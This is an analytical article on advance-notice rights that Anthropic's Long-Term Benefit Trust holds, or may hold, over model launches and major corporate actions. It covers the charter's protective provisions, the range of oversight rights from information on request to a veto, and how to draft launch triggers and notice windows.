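# Advance notice to an outside trust before frontier model launches and other major corporate actions

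## What a right to advance notice is

A right to advance notice obliges a company to tell an outside party about certain actions before it takes them, but does not by itself let that party stop them. The leading case in AI is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which must notify the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) before it takes certain major actions, reportedly including the launch of new models. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

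Much of the answer turns on what else the outside party can do with the knowledge, and that is a matter of company law.

### The company law behind it

Stockholders own a corporation and elect its board of directors. The board hires and supervises the chief executive, and the executives make the daily decisions, which usually include when a product ships. The corporation's founding document is its certificate of incorporation, or charter, which it files with the state. The charter ranks above the bylaws, the company's internal rules, and the board generally cannot change it without a stockholder vote. A right in the charter is therefore harder to take away than the same right in a company policy.

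A company can issue classes of stock with different voting and economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of selling shares to the public, describes five classes. Class A shares, which are offered to the public, carry one vote each. Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, have the same economic rights but ordinarily no vote. The other three classes have no economic rights. Class E is for employees, a single Class F share lets the co-founders cast 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, and Class T belongs to the Trust.

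Directors owe fiduciary duties, which require them to make decisions carefully and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, these duties push directors toward stockholders' financial interests, most strongly when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

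A public benefit corporation (PBC) loosens this. Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, created the form in 2013. Directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In a case like Gadinis's, a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a PBC up for sale does not have to get the highest reasonable price for its stock, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

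For an AI lab, PBC status means that the board may hold back a model even if the company loses some revenue, and stockholders would have a hard time suing over it. It is much less clear that anyone could force the board to hold one back. CNA explains that only stockholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth of it, can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting the public benefit. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that the status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to bring such a suit.

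### Why Anthropic created the Trust

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 to try to supply the missing pressure. Its announcement argued that the usual ways of holding directors to account all favor financial returns, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and directors often receive part of their pay in stock. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public can't bargain with the company, although an accident with a powerful AI system, or its misuse, might do the public great harm. Economists call such harm an externality, and Anthropic argued that the larger the externalities, the worse the default rules serve people outside the company. The founders expected trouble over the timing of launches, among other things, and did not want investors or competition to push them into launching a model they were unsure about. Israel told Time that having the best model on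 the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe.

Anthropic's solution was to add a new kind of stockholder, the Trust. It has up to five trustees, who hold no equity and are paid only for their time. Its main power is to elect and remove the Class T directors, who now make up a majority of the board. As of late October 2026, the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris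 Stubbs to the trust*).

The Trust is a purpose trust. The trustees of an ordinary trust manage property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, and its trustees must use their powers to pursue that goal. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman say the Trust's goal matches the company's own, which is to combine profit with the mission and with the interests of the people the company affects. They drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they know it well but are not independent observers. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the sitting trustees now choose new ones, much as the board of a nonprofit hospital chooses its new members.

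A right to advance notice does not make the trustees managers. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make the consequential decisions and the Trust to focus on extreme events and long-range risks, not ordinary commercial strategy. A model launch can be a matter of commercial strategy or of extreme risk. Most launches are routine, but one that goes badly wrong may look routine the week before, which is much of the reason for telling the trustees about launches.

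### Protective provisions, with and without the block

The charter terms that entitle the Trust to notice are called protective provisions, a name that comes from venture capital. A fund that invests in a young company usually takes preferred stock, which is paid before common stock if the company is sold, and usually ends up with a minority of the votes. To make up for that, it asks for protective provisions, which list things the company may not do without the preferred holders' consent. These typically include selling the company, issuing stock that ranks ahead of theirs, and changing the charter to their disadvantage.

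Suppose a startup's founders hold 70% of the votes and a fund holds 20%. The founders want to raise money by issuing stock that would rank ahead of the fund's. They can win an ordinary vote without the fund's support. With a protective provision, they also need the fund's consent, and if it refuses, they have to offer better terms or drop the plan. A right to advance notice only requires the founders to tell the fund before they issue the stock. They can still issue it if the fund objects.

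The fund could still refuse to invest in the next round, or ask a court to block the deal if it thought the directors were breaching their duties. But it would have these powers even without the letter, and would only learn from the letter when to use them.

Anthropic's version is of this weaker kind. Anthropic wrote that the Class T stock includes "protective provisions" (its own quotation marks) that entitle the Trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. Anyone who knows the term from investment documents would expect a right to block those actions. Unlike the fund, the Trust can't make a commercial threat, because it has no money in the company to withhold and no stake worth selling, but it does have power over board seats.

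### From information to veto

Advance notice is one of several rights that an outside body might hold over a company's decisions. Five such rights, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, are information on request, advance notice, consultation, notice with a waiting period, and a veto.

On day 0, the chief executive of a lab decides to release a new model on day 10. On day 6, the lab's testers find that the model will give working help with breaking into computer networks if the user presents the request as a training exercise. Management believes a filter will catch most such requests and keeps the release date. The part-time members of a small independent body outside the lab would want two more weeks of testing if they knew.

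With only a right to information on request, the body's members may well not find out in time. The lab must answer their questions but need not volunteer anything, and they won't ask about a release they haven't heard of. They then learn of the launch on day 10, along with everyone else. If a member happens to ask on day 7 for all recent test results, the body gets the bad finding three days before the launch, assuming the lab answers promptly. Anthropic's trustees have this kind of right. Morley and colleagues describe it as a broad power to request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, though the company may withhold material for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense.

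With a right to advance notice, the body no longer has to rely on luck to learn of a release beforehand. Suppose the lab must tell the body before any release, with no minimum period, and on day 8 it gives notice of a release planned for day 10. The members have two days to call the chief executive, object in writing, or ask directors to raise the matter at the board. If they can also demand information, they know what to demand. If they appoint some of the directors, those directors have a reason to listen. The lab can still ignore them and lawfully release the model on day 10. Because the clause sets no minimum period, the lab could even have waited until the evening of day 9 to give notice.

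A consultation right means that the lab must also let the body respond, and must consider the response before going ahead. When the members write on day 9 asking for their two weeks, someone with authority over the release has to read and weigh the letter and, if the clause calls for reasons, write down why the date stands. It is uncomfortable to give written reasons carelessly, since they will be on file if the filter fails. Still, the lab can consider the letter in the afternoon, reject it, and release the model the next morning, and it would be hard to prove that nobody took the letter seriously. Anthropic has a consultation right against the Trust: the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive, and consider their views, when they appoint new trustees. Anthropic also says that the trustees advise its board and leadership on critical decisions, but that describes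 a practice, which a company can drop just when the advice becomes unwelcome. A consultation right would require the company to keep hearing and considering the advice.

A waiting period pushes back the release date. If the lab may not release a model until 14 days after notice, then notice on day 8 puts the earliest release on day 22. To release on day 10 as planned, the lab would have had to give notice four days before the chief executive settled on the date. The members get their two weeks whether or not the lab agrees with them, and can use the time to have an outside expert attack the filter or to press for a board meeting. If they have the power to replace directors, they may have time to use it. When the 14 days are up, the lab can release the model over their objection.

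Anthropic's charter has contained a short wait of this kind, though for a different action. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a 2024 post that first appeared on the blog AI Lab Watch, reported a term giving the Trust five calendar days to intervene before the company sold or transferred stock carrying 50% or more of the votes. Anthropic has since amended the charter. The example also shows that the second and fourth rungs can overlap, because a notice clause with a minimum number of days works as a waiting period if the company may not act until those days have passed. If late notice only breaches a promise, the company can still act on schedule, and any dispute comes afterward.

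Ranking a waiting period above consultation is debatable, since a company can let the period pass without listening to anyone. The wait is worth more to a body that can use the time to act, for example by changing the board, but a body with no other powers might gain more from a guaranteed hearing than from a two-week wait.

With a veto, by contrast, the lab cannot lawfully release the model on day 10, or on day 22, until the body approves. The members do not have to persuade anyone, and if they do nothing, the model stays unreleased. They can also bargain, for example by agreeing to release on day 17 if the filter passes an outside test. But they have to understand the test results well enough to decide, and they share responsibility for the outcome, including any delay that turns out to have been pointless. The venture fund has this kind of veto when someone wants to sell the company.

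The ladder ranks rights one at a time, but real bodies hold several at once. Anthropic and its lawyers describe the Trust's right over major company actions as advance notice, with information on request lower on the ladder. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and says the Trust can stop company decisions. That could be true in at least two ways without a general veto. The Class T directors are a majority of the board and could vote a plan down, although they would be bound by directors' duties and need not do what the trustees want. The Trust also has a veto over one matter that directly affects it. The pseudonymous writer loops, who read the charter as it stood before the stock market listing, found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that nobody could convert the Class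 T stock into ordinary shares without the Trust's consent. Neither gives the Trust a veto over a model launch. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, as loops notes, so it may contain consent rights that outsiders have not seen.

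## What Anthropic's documents require

Three documents matter most for the Trust's rights. The Charter creates the Class T stock and contains the protective provisions. The Trust Agreement sets up the Trust and governs how the trustees run it. A third agreement, between the trustees and the company, lets the trustees request information. Anthropic and its outside counsel have each published a summary of the arrangement, but neither summary quotes the notice clause.

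Outsiders have been able to read the Charter for years, because Delaware sells copies to anyone who asks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the 2024 Charter and its earlier versions and put them in an online folder. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) later found the folder by asking Claude. Stein-Perlman read the Charter carefully for his post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, but he has no legal training and warned that he would probably miss a well-hidden loophole. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) analyzed the Charter as it stood early in 2026 in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Both readings predate the stock market listing.

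### From committee to Class T stock

Anthropic planned for something like the Trust from its first year. Its 2021 Series A investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic says it used the time in between to look for weaknesses in the legal structure and consider whom to appoint. When it closed its Series C round in 2023, it put the current version of the structure into the Charter and gave investors from that round onward their own board seat.

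The Trust's power over the board then grew in steps. According to Fried and Reiter, the Charter let the Trust elect one of five directors at first, a second once the company had raised $5 billion (or in May 2026, if that came sooner), and a third at $6 billion (or in May 2027). Anthropic raised the money long before those dates. Stein-Perlman expected the Trust to gain its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the Trust elects four of them.

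The one notice term that Stein-Perlman describes in detail also took effect in July 2024. He gives no reason for the date, but the timing makes sense given the second seat. A few days' warning is not much use to a body that elects one director in five, but it becomes more useful once that body elects two and will soon elect a majority.

The dates in the Charter do not reliably show when anyone used a power. The Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic announced the choice, Jay Kreps, in May 2024.

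### Consent for some changes, notice for others

The protective provisions are in Article IV, section D, paragraph 5 of the pre-listing Charter. Under 5(a), some changes that would weaken the Trust's power to elect directors need its consent. Under 5(b), the company only has to notify the Trust before carrying out certain major transactions. The table also includes two actions that readers might expect to find on the list.

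| Action | What the Trust gets | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the board terms to take away the Trust's seats | Consent | Article IV.D.5(a) |
| Converting the Class T stock | The Trust decides | Article IV.D.4(b) |
| Selling or transferring stock with 50% or more of the votes | Five calendar days' notice | Article IV.D.5(b) |
| Changing the public benefit purpose | No notice | Fried and Reiter's reading |
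| Launching a new model | No known Charter right | Press report only |

The consent tier stops Anthropic from giving the Trust's board seats to someone else by rewriting Article VIII, the separate part of the Charter that sets who elects which directors. Stein-Perlman concluded that 5(a) prevents this, though he first thought Anthropic could do it without changing the Class T stock. The Trust's veto over converting its stock blocks another way around the Trust.

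Read literally, these two terms would prevent anyone from disempowering the Trust without its consent. Stein-Perlman thought this reading "seems crazy", and it is hard to reconcile with the article on amendments. Morley and colleagues say a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's rights without the trustees' agreement. So the consent tier seems to protect the Trust from the board and from an ordinary stockholder majority, but not from the supermajority override. A lawyer should check how the two articles fit together before anyone copies them.

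The best-documented trigger in the notice tier involves stock carrying at least half the votes. Fried and Reiter also give the notice period as five days, so it seems to have stayed the same from the 2024 Charter to the 2026 one.

If Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to issue a large technology company new stock carrying 55% of the votes, the buyer would have become the most powerful stockholder and held much of the vote needed to override the Trust. Under 5(b), Anthropic would have had to tell the Trust five calendar days before the deal went through. If it gave notice on a Friday evening, the trustees would have had three working days. They could not have refused the deal, but by then they elected most of the board, and they would have known they might soon lose that power.

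As Stein-Perlman summarizes it, the trigger has some gaps. If the same buyer took stock with 30% of the votes in March and 25% in September, neither deal alone would reach half. Many transaction clauses add related deals together, but it is unclear from the summary whether this one does. The duty also applies when Anthropic sells or transfers stock, so some other item on the list would have to cover a buyer who went directly to existing stockholders.

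Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he admitted that he didn't know how much this would burden the company. Fried and Reiter mention that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, which gave the new investors about 8% of the company. If their stock had carried votes in proportion, the round would have required notice under a 2% threshold but not under a 50% one. A healthy company is unlikely to hold a funding round large enough to reach 50%. The higher threshold makes sense if the clause is meant to warn the trustees of a takeover, but alerting them to a gradual shift of power among the investors would require something closer to 2%.

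The full list of triggers is longer. The voting-power trigger is item (3)(a) in its part of the clause, so at least two items come before it, but Stein-Perlman doesn't name them. Such lists often include mergers and sales of the whole business. It is reasonable to guess that Anthropic's does too, but a drafter who wants to use the list as a precedent needs the Charter itself.

Fried and Reiter point out that the Charter does not require notice before a change to the public benefit purpose. This is odd because the trustees must use their powers to serve that same purpose. Anthropic has changed the wording before. Willison found that the earliest document, from 2021, committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

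The omission may matter less than it seems, because under Delaware law an amendment to the purpose would normally have to go through the board, where the Class T directors hold a majority and would hear of it. The trustees would have no right to notice under this clause. The purpose also seems to lack the special protection that the Trust's own terms have. According to Stein-Perlman, the higher bar for amendments covers the Class T terms and the amendment article itself, and the purpose is in neither. The drafters may have thought a board majority was enough protection, but if so, the purpose depends more on the directors than on the trustees.

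### Where notice of model launches comes from

Around September 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Trust gets advance notice of major actions, including the launch of new models. No Charter clause requiring this notice has come to light. The source of the right determines how easily Anthropic could take it away.

Anthropic's summary of the protective provisions is broad enough to include a launch, since a much stronger model could change the company's business. But the summary paraphrases a list, and the items outsiders have described are transactions.

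Morley and colleagues describe the notice as covering "certain key actions by the board". The board would normally have to approve a merger or a large issue of stock, but not a product release. Protective provisions also usually deal with events that might happen once or twice in a company's life, and model launches are much more frequent. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, mentions four versions of Anthropic's Opus model (4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5) in a discussion of the company's 2026 results, and Opus is only one of its product lines. It therefore seems unlikely that the Charter covered launches before the listing.

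Anthropic may have added launches when it rewrote the Charter for the listing, which would fit the timing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters story, shows that reporters were seeing copies of the draft filing in late September, and that The Information had published some of the details earlier that month. The Financial Times could have been describing a new term, or a sentence in the draft about how the company works with its trustees. This is easy to check by seeing whether launches are on the list in the restated Charter, which the company has to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission if it lists its stock in the United States.

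A contract could also require notice of launches. Under their information agreement, the trustees have to ask for information before the company must provide it. They could make a standing request, such as "tell us at least a week before you release any frontier model, and send the safety test results". If the agreement allows requests about future events, the company would then have to notify them of launches, even though the contract never uses the word "launch". Such a request would be sensible, but there is no public evidence that the trustees have made one.

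Company policy is a stronger candidate, because Anthropic has had such a rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they need. Under the October 2024 version, if the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided to go ahead with a model after a full capability assessment, they had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the Trust before moving forward. A journalist could fairly describe this as advance notice of a launch. The rule did not set a number of days, and it was tied to a particular safety process, so it did not necessarily cover every release.

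Fried and Reiter write that Anthropic has relaxed its safety policies under competitive pressure before. They quote a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic would stop holding back work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released one at least as good. That change did not concern the Trust's right to notice of launches, but competitive pressure is also strongest around a launch, when the company might find it least convenient to have to tell the trustees.

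Finally, the trustees may hear about launches by attending board meetings. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that the trustees often attend these meetings, advise on policy and safety, and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The pay suggests that their involvement is more than occasional. But this is one anonymous source, and the article gives no fixed schedule for the meetings. If the board met once a quarter, the company could easily decide to launch a model and release it between two meetings. And unless some document gives the trustees a right to attend, the company could stop inviting them.

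Other descriptions of the Trust also give notice little or no attention. Weinberg and Pau write that the Trust has "one major formal power", electing most of the board. Anthropic said when it announced a new trustee in January 2026 that the Trust selects directors and advises the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. The trustees would find it hard to advise on risks without hearing about new models, so the company presumably tells them about at least the important ones. That somewhat supports the Financial Times report, but it doesn't make the notice a legal right.

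On this evidence, the launch notice is most likely a policy or practice rather than a charter right, though a restated Charter that lists launches would overturn that conclusion. Until someone finds such a clause, a drafter should not cite Anthropic as a precedent for a charter right to launch notice, and a trustee should not assume that the five-day period applies to launches.

### What the trustees can ask for

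The trustees' agreement with the company is broader than the notice clause in most ways, but it applies only when the trustees ask. They can request resources as well as information. Requests have to serve the Trust's purpose, which includes the responsible development of advanced AI, so it would be hard to argue that safety tests on an unreleased model fall outside that purpose.

The lawyers give two examples of grounds for refusal, customer confidentiality and clearly unreasonable expense or effort. Morley and colleagues add that the second applies where the effort "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the Trust. The words "clearly" and "manifestly" favor the trustees, since the company can't refuse merely because a request is expensive or because it doubts the answer will be useful.

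The strength of these grounds depends on the request. If the trustees ask for a report that the safety team has already written on a new model, providing it costs almost nothing. The report might include transcripts from a customer who tried the model early, but the company could remove those and send the rest. If the trustees instead ask for a new round of tests by outside experts, the company would need to provide fees, computing time and perhaps a delay to the launch. It would then have an argument for refusing, though the benefit of testing a model that might be dangerous could also be very large. The published summary doesn't specify who decides if the two sides disagree. It also doesn't specify how quickly the company has to answer, and if a launch is four days away, a slow answer would leave the trustees without the information before launch, just as a refusal would.

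The two grounds are only examples, and the full agreement may contain others. Its drafters very likely considered trade secrets, legal advice and security. An exception for sensitive security information could matter a lot, because the most worrying results about a new model are often the ones a company least wants to circulate. Trustees elsewhere who are offered an agreement like this should ask for the complete list of exceptions, since one badly worded exception can make a broad right narrow.

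Morley and colleagues say that the Charter, the Trust Agreement and the key agreements between the Trust and the company all use the same process for amendments that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. If the information agreement is one of those key agreements, Anthropic's management can't cancel it on its own, so a standing request for notice of launches would be better protected in it than in a safety policy.

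### What the stock market listing changed

Fried and Reiter counted three classes of stock in the pre-listing Charter (common, Class T and preferred). There are now five. The Trust keeps its power over most board seats, now through a single Class T share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The more important addition is the founder share, which belongs to Founder LLC. The seven co-founders decide by majority vote how to use it. The founder share carries 50.1% of the vote, which also counts in elections for the directors whom the Trust does not elect, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

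If Anthropic kept the wording of the old notice trigger, the founder share would change how it works. All the Class A shares together now carry 49.9% of the vote on general matters, so someone who bought every one of them would still not have half the votes. Apart from unusual cases, only a transfer that included the founder share could set off a 50% trigger. The Trust would no longer get notice under that trigger of an outside investor slowly gaining power. It might get notice if the founders handed their control to somebody else, provided the trigger covers transfers by a stockholder as well as by the company. Creating the founder share may itself have required notice under the old Charter, since it put more than half the votes in the hands of a new entity, but that depends on whether the clause treats issuing stock as selling it.

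The listing may also have given the founders and employees together the power to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, reads the filing this way because a special class of employee stock votes on certain matters. He also reads it to mean that the Trust will end up running the company once enough of the founders have left. The five-day notice would be more useful to the trustees then, when no founder bloc could outvote everyone else.

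Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the Trust would lose its stock. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, reports that the filing covers what happens if the Class T stock goes away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the stock passed to someone who was not bound by the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose, but this would not give the former trustees any right to notice. The protective provisions belong to the Class T stock, so whoever held the stock would presumably get the notices.

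Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A committee like this could review a model before release without any of the trustees hearing about it, and the Trust would then depend on the directors to pass on a warning. Directors have duties of confidentiality to the company, so a drafter who wants the trustees to see what the committee sees should say so in the clause.

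Press coverage of the filing focuses on who elects whom and doesn't settle whether the five-day notice is still in force or whether the list of triggers changed. Readers can check both in the restated Charter. Outsiders have only summaries of the Trust Agreement and the agreement on information, so they can't tell what else the company may withhold, whether it has promised the trustees notice of launches, or whether the trustees have to do anything when a notice arrives.

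## Drafting the clause: the trigger, the timing and the contents

Nobody has found a launch trigger in Anthropic's Charter, so a drafter would have to write one from scratch. This is harder than writing a trigger for a stock sale because a lab trains a model, uses it internally, shows it to a few partners, sells it to everyone and then keeps changing it, and can call the result whatever it likes. If the trigger is too narrow, the lab can launch a dangerous model without telling the trustees, but if it is too broad, the trustees will get so many notices that they stop reading them.

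### What counts as a new model

A clause can identify new models by name, by the computing power used in training, by ability, or by safety test results. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, contains some sensible criteria for choosing among these. According to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can know early on that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Trustees would want the definition in a private clause to meet the same criteria and to have some connection to danger, but no single definition does all of this.

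A trigger based on model names is simple, and anyone can check a name on the company's website, but the company picks the names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a name trigger would have produced two notices for one model. Failing to give notice is a more serious error. A name trigger would produce no notice if Anthropic put a stronger model behind an existing name or loosened the filters on a model already on sale.

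Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The company knows the rough figure in advance because it has to reserve the chips. The trustees would have to rely on the company's figure, since Anthropic's public model summaries don't give one.

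Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. A lab can train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, as meeting its CB-1 threshold. A model meets that threshold if it could significantly help a person with basic technical training make an existing type of chemical or biological weapon.

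A capability trigger compares the new model with the company's earlier ones. Anthropic combines many tests into a single index, on which Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. If the clause required notice only for a new record, the trustees would not hear about Sonnet 5.5, although it came within about a point of the record. Requiring notice for any model within two points of the record would fix that. The harder problem is that the company chooses the tests and decides how hard to try to get the model's best performance on them. A drafter can list the tests in a schedule, but tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, so someone has to be able to replace them, and if the company can do that alone, it can weaken the trigger.

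A risk trigger depends on what the safety tests found. A clause covering every model that "meets" CB-1 would include Haiku 5.5 and probably most of what Anthropic now releases, while one covering only the first model to cross a threshold would produce very few notices. Both versions reward a company for not finishing its tests, because an unrun test can't produce a finding. A safer clause would require notice unless the company has ruled out the higher threshold.

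### Counting the notices for 2026

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how much these definitions differ. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which omits Mythos Preview and the November models. Systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* dates Mythos Preview to April 7, and Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the November models. The last column shows whether the model was more capable than any model Anthropic had already made generally available.

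| Date | Release | New names | Capability advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Opus 4.6 | 1 | Yes |
| February 17 | Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | No |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview (by invitation) | 1 | Yes |
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 | 1 | Yes |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 | 1 | Yes |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2 | Yes |
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 | 1 | No |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | 1 | No |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 2 | Yes |
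| September 22 | Opus 5.5 | 1 | Arguable |
| September 28 | Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | No |
| October 7 | Haiku 5.5 | 1 | No |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 2 | Yes |

A name trigger would have produced 16 notices, or 13 if one notice could cover two names on the same day. That is about one every three weeks, and the trustees would have learned little from several of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), for example, describes the model's performance as close to the older Opus 4.8's, at a lower price.

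A capability trigger would have produced seven or eight notices. Some cases are clear, such as Fable 5, which Anthropic said exceeded every model it had ever made generally available. Opus 5.5 is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it "the new leading model" but also puts it level with Fable 5.1 on most work, and a company that wanted to avoid giving notice could quote the second description. If the clause compared each new model with every earlier one, including invitation-only models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would probably not have triggered notice, because Mythos Preview had already come out.

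One possible risk trigger is CB-2, Anthropic's next threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found that Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and all three of the 5.5 models fell short of it, and the weaker models from earlier in the year very likely did too. On that basis, the trigger would have produced no notices for the first twelve dates in the table. That should worry a drafter, because Anthropic went through several generations of models in those months.

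All three definitions would also have missed two events that trustees would want to know about. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after launching them, and restored it on July 1, which the definitions would miss because bringing back an old model creates no new name, ability or threshold. In August, when it launched no models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models will behave in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity testing made the company less certain.

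The capability trigger seems the best starting point, with additions for newly crossed risk thresholds, weaker safeguards and models that return after a safety suspension. Based on the 2026 record, that would mean perhaps nine or ten notices a year, few enough for part-time trustees to read properly. The company could report routine releases in a monthly list.

### What counts as a launch

"Launch" could mean the start of training, the first internal use, a limited preview, general release or the publication of the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it on one's own computers). An early trigger gives the trustees more influence but less information.

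At the start of training, the company can still change almost everything about the model, but it has no test results to report. A notice at this stage could state the model's planned size and purpose and the safety tests to come. But it could become a formality, because labs start and abandon many training runs.

Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model's system card, Anthropic had an early version in internal use on February 24, six weeks before the preview. If a model can break into computer systems or sabotage research, the danger starts when employees give it real work. The line between use and testing is blurry, so a company could call almost any internal work a test. A clause can partly prevent this by naming the uses that matter most, such as work on training the next model.

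A general-release trigger would have missed Mythos Preview, since Anthropic offered it only by invitation, for defensive cybersecurity work. SB 53 handles this case better because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It makes an exception where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The clause needs a similar exception, or a company would have to give notice before outside testers had any results to include in it. METR and other outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before its release, for example. But a company could describe a preview with fifty business customers as an evaluation, so the clause should limit the exception to people who only test the model and report back.

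A company can pull a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't take back weights it has published. It should probably have to give separate, longer notice before publishing weights, even if the model is already on sale.

Governments have had to settle the same questions. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk notes that the act's compute threshold is the same as California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a transparency report among the duties of every covered developer. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and comes with a voluntary Code of Practice for developers.

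| | Covered model | When the developer reports on a model | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Before or at deployment, to the public | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Before or at deployment, to the public | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing it will; safety report by market launch | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

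The California and New York reports may be published at the same time as the model, which gives no warning. The EU's compute notice can arrive before training ends, but it goes to the European Commission and contains little about what the model can do. The Code allows some developers to file the full safety report up to 15 business days late if they send a shorter one first. The Commission can change the compute threshold, so a clause that refers to it should specify whether it means the threshold as later amended or the threshold on the date of signing.

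SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Mythos Preview went from internal use to outside customers in about six weeks, half the default interval.

A drafter could borrow the statutory definitions, since the company's lawyers have to apply them anyway and courts or regulators may eventually clarify them. SB 53's phrase "substantially modified version" is useful because it brings major updates within the reporting duty. But the company describes in its own published framework how it decides what is substantial, so a trust would do better to agree with the company in advance on how to decide that.

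### What fits into 5, 30 or 60 days

Most of Anthropic's trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere, so a notice window gives them far fewer working hours than its length suggests. Suppose a clause had required notice before the launch of Fable 5.2 on Monday, November 9.

| Window | Notice arrives | What the trustees could do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Wednesday, November 4 | Read a summary, question the safety team on one call, send an objection |
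| 30 days | Saturday, October 10 | Read the full results, get written answers, have an expert review the evidence |
| 60 days | Thursday, September 10 | Arrange new tests, wait for fixes and test again |

The five calendar days in Anthropic's known notice clause would have left three working days at most. That is enough for trustees who already understand the model and have one specific worry.

With 30 days' notice, the trustees might read the results by October 16 and send questions. The company answers by October 23. An outside expert, who must first sign a confidentiality agreement, reports on October 30. The trustees object on Monday, November 2, and the company replies that Friday. This schedule works, but one slow answer would use up all the spare time. A drafter should therefore set deadlines for the company's answers as well as for the notice.

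Sixty days' notice would allow proper testing, but the model might not be ready to test that early. On September 10, Fable 5.1 was nine days old and its successor was probably still in training, so the company's notice would have relied heavily on forecasts.

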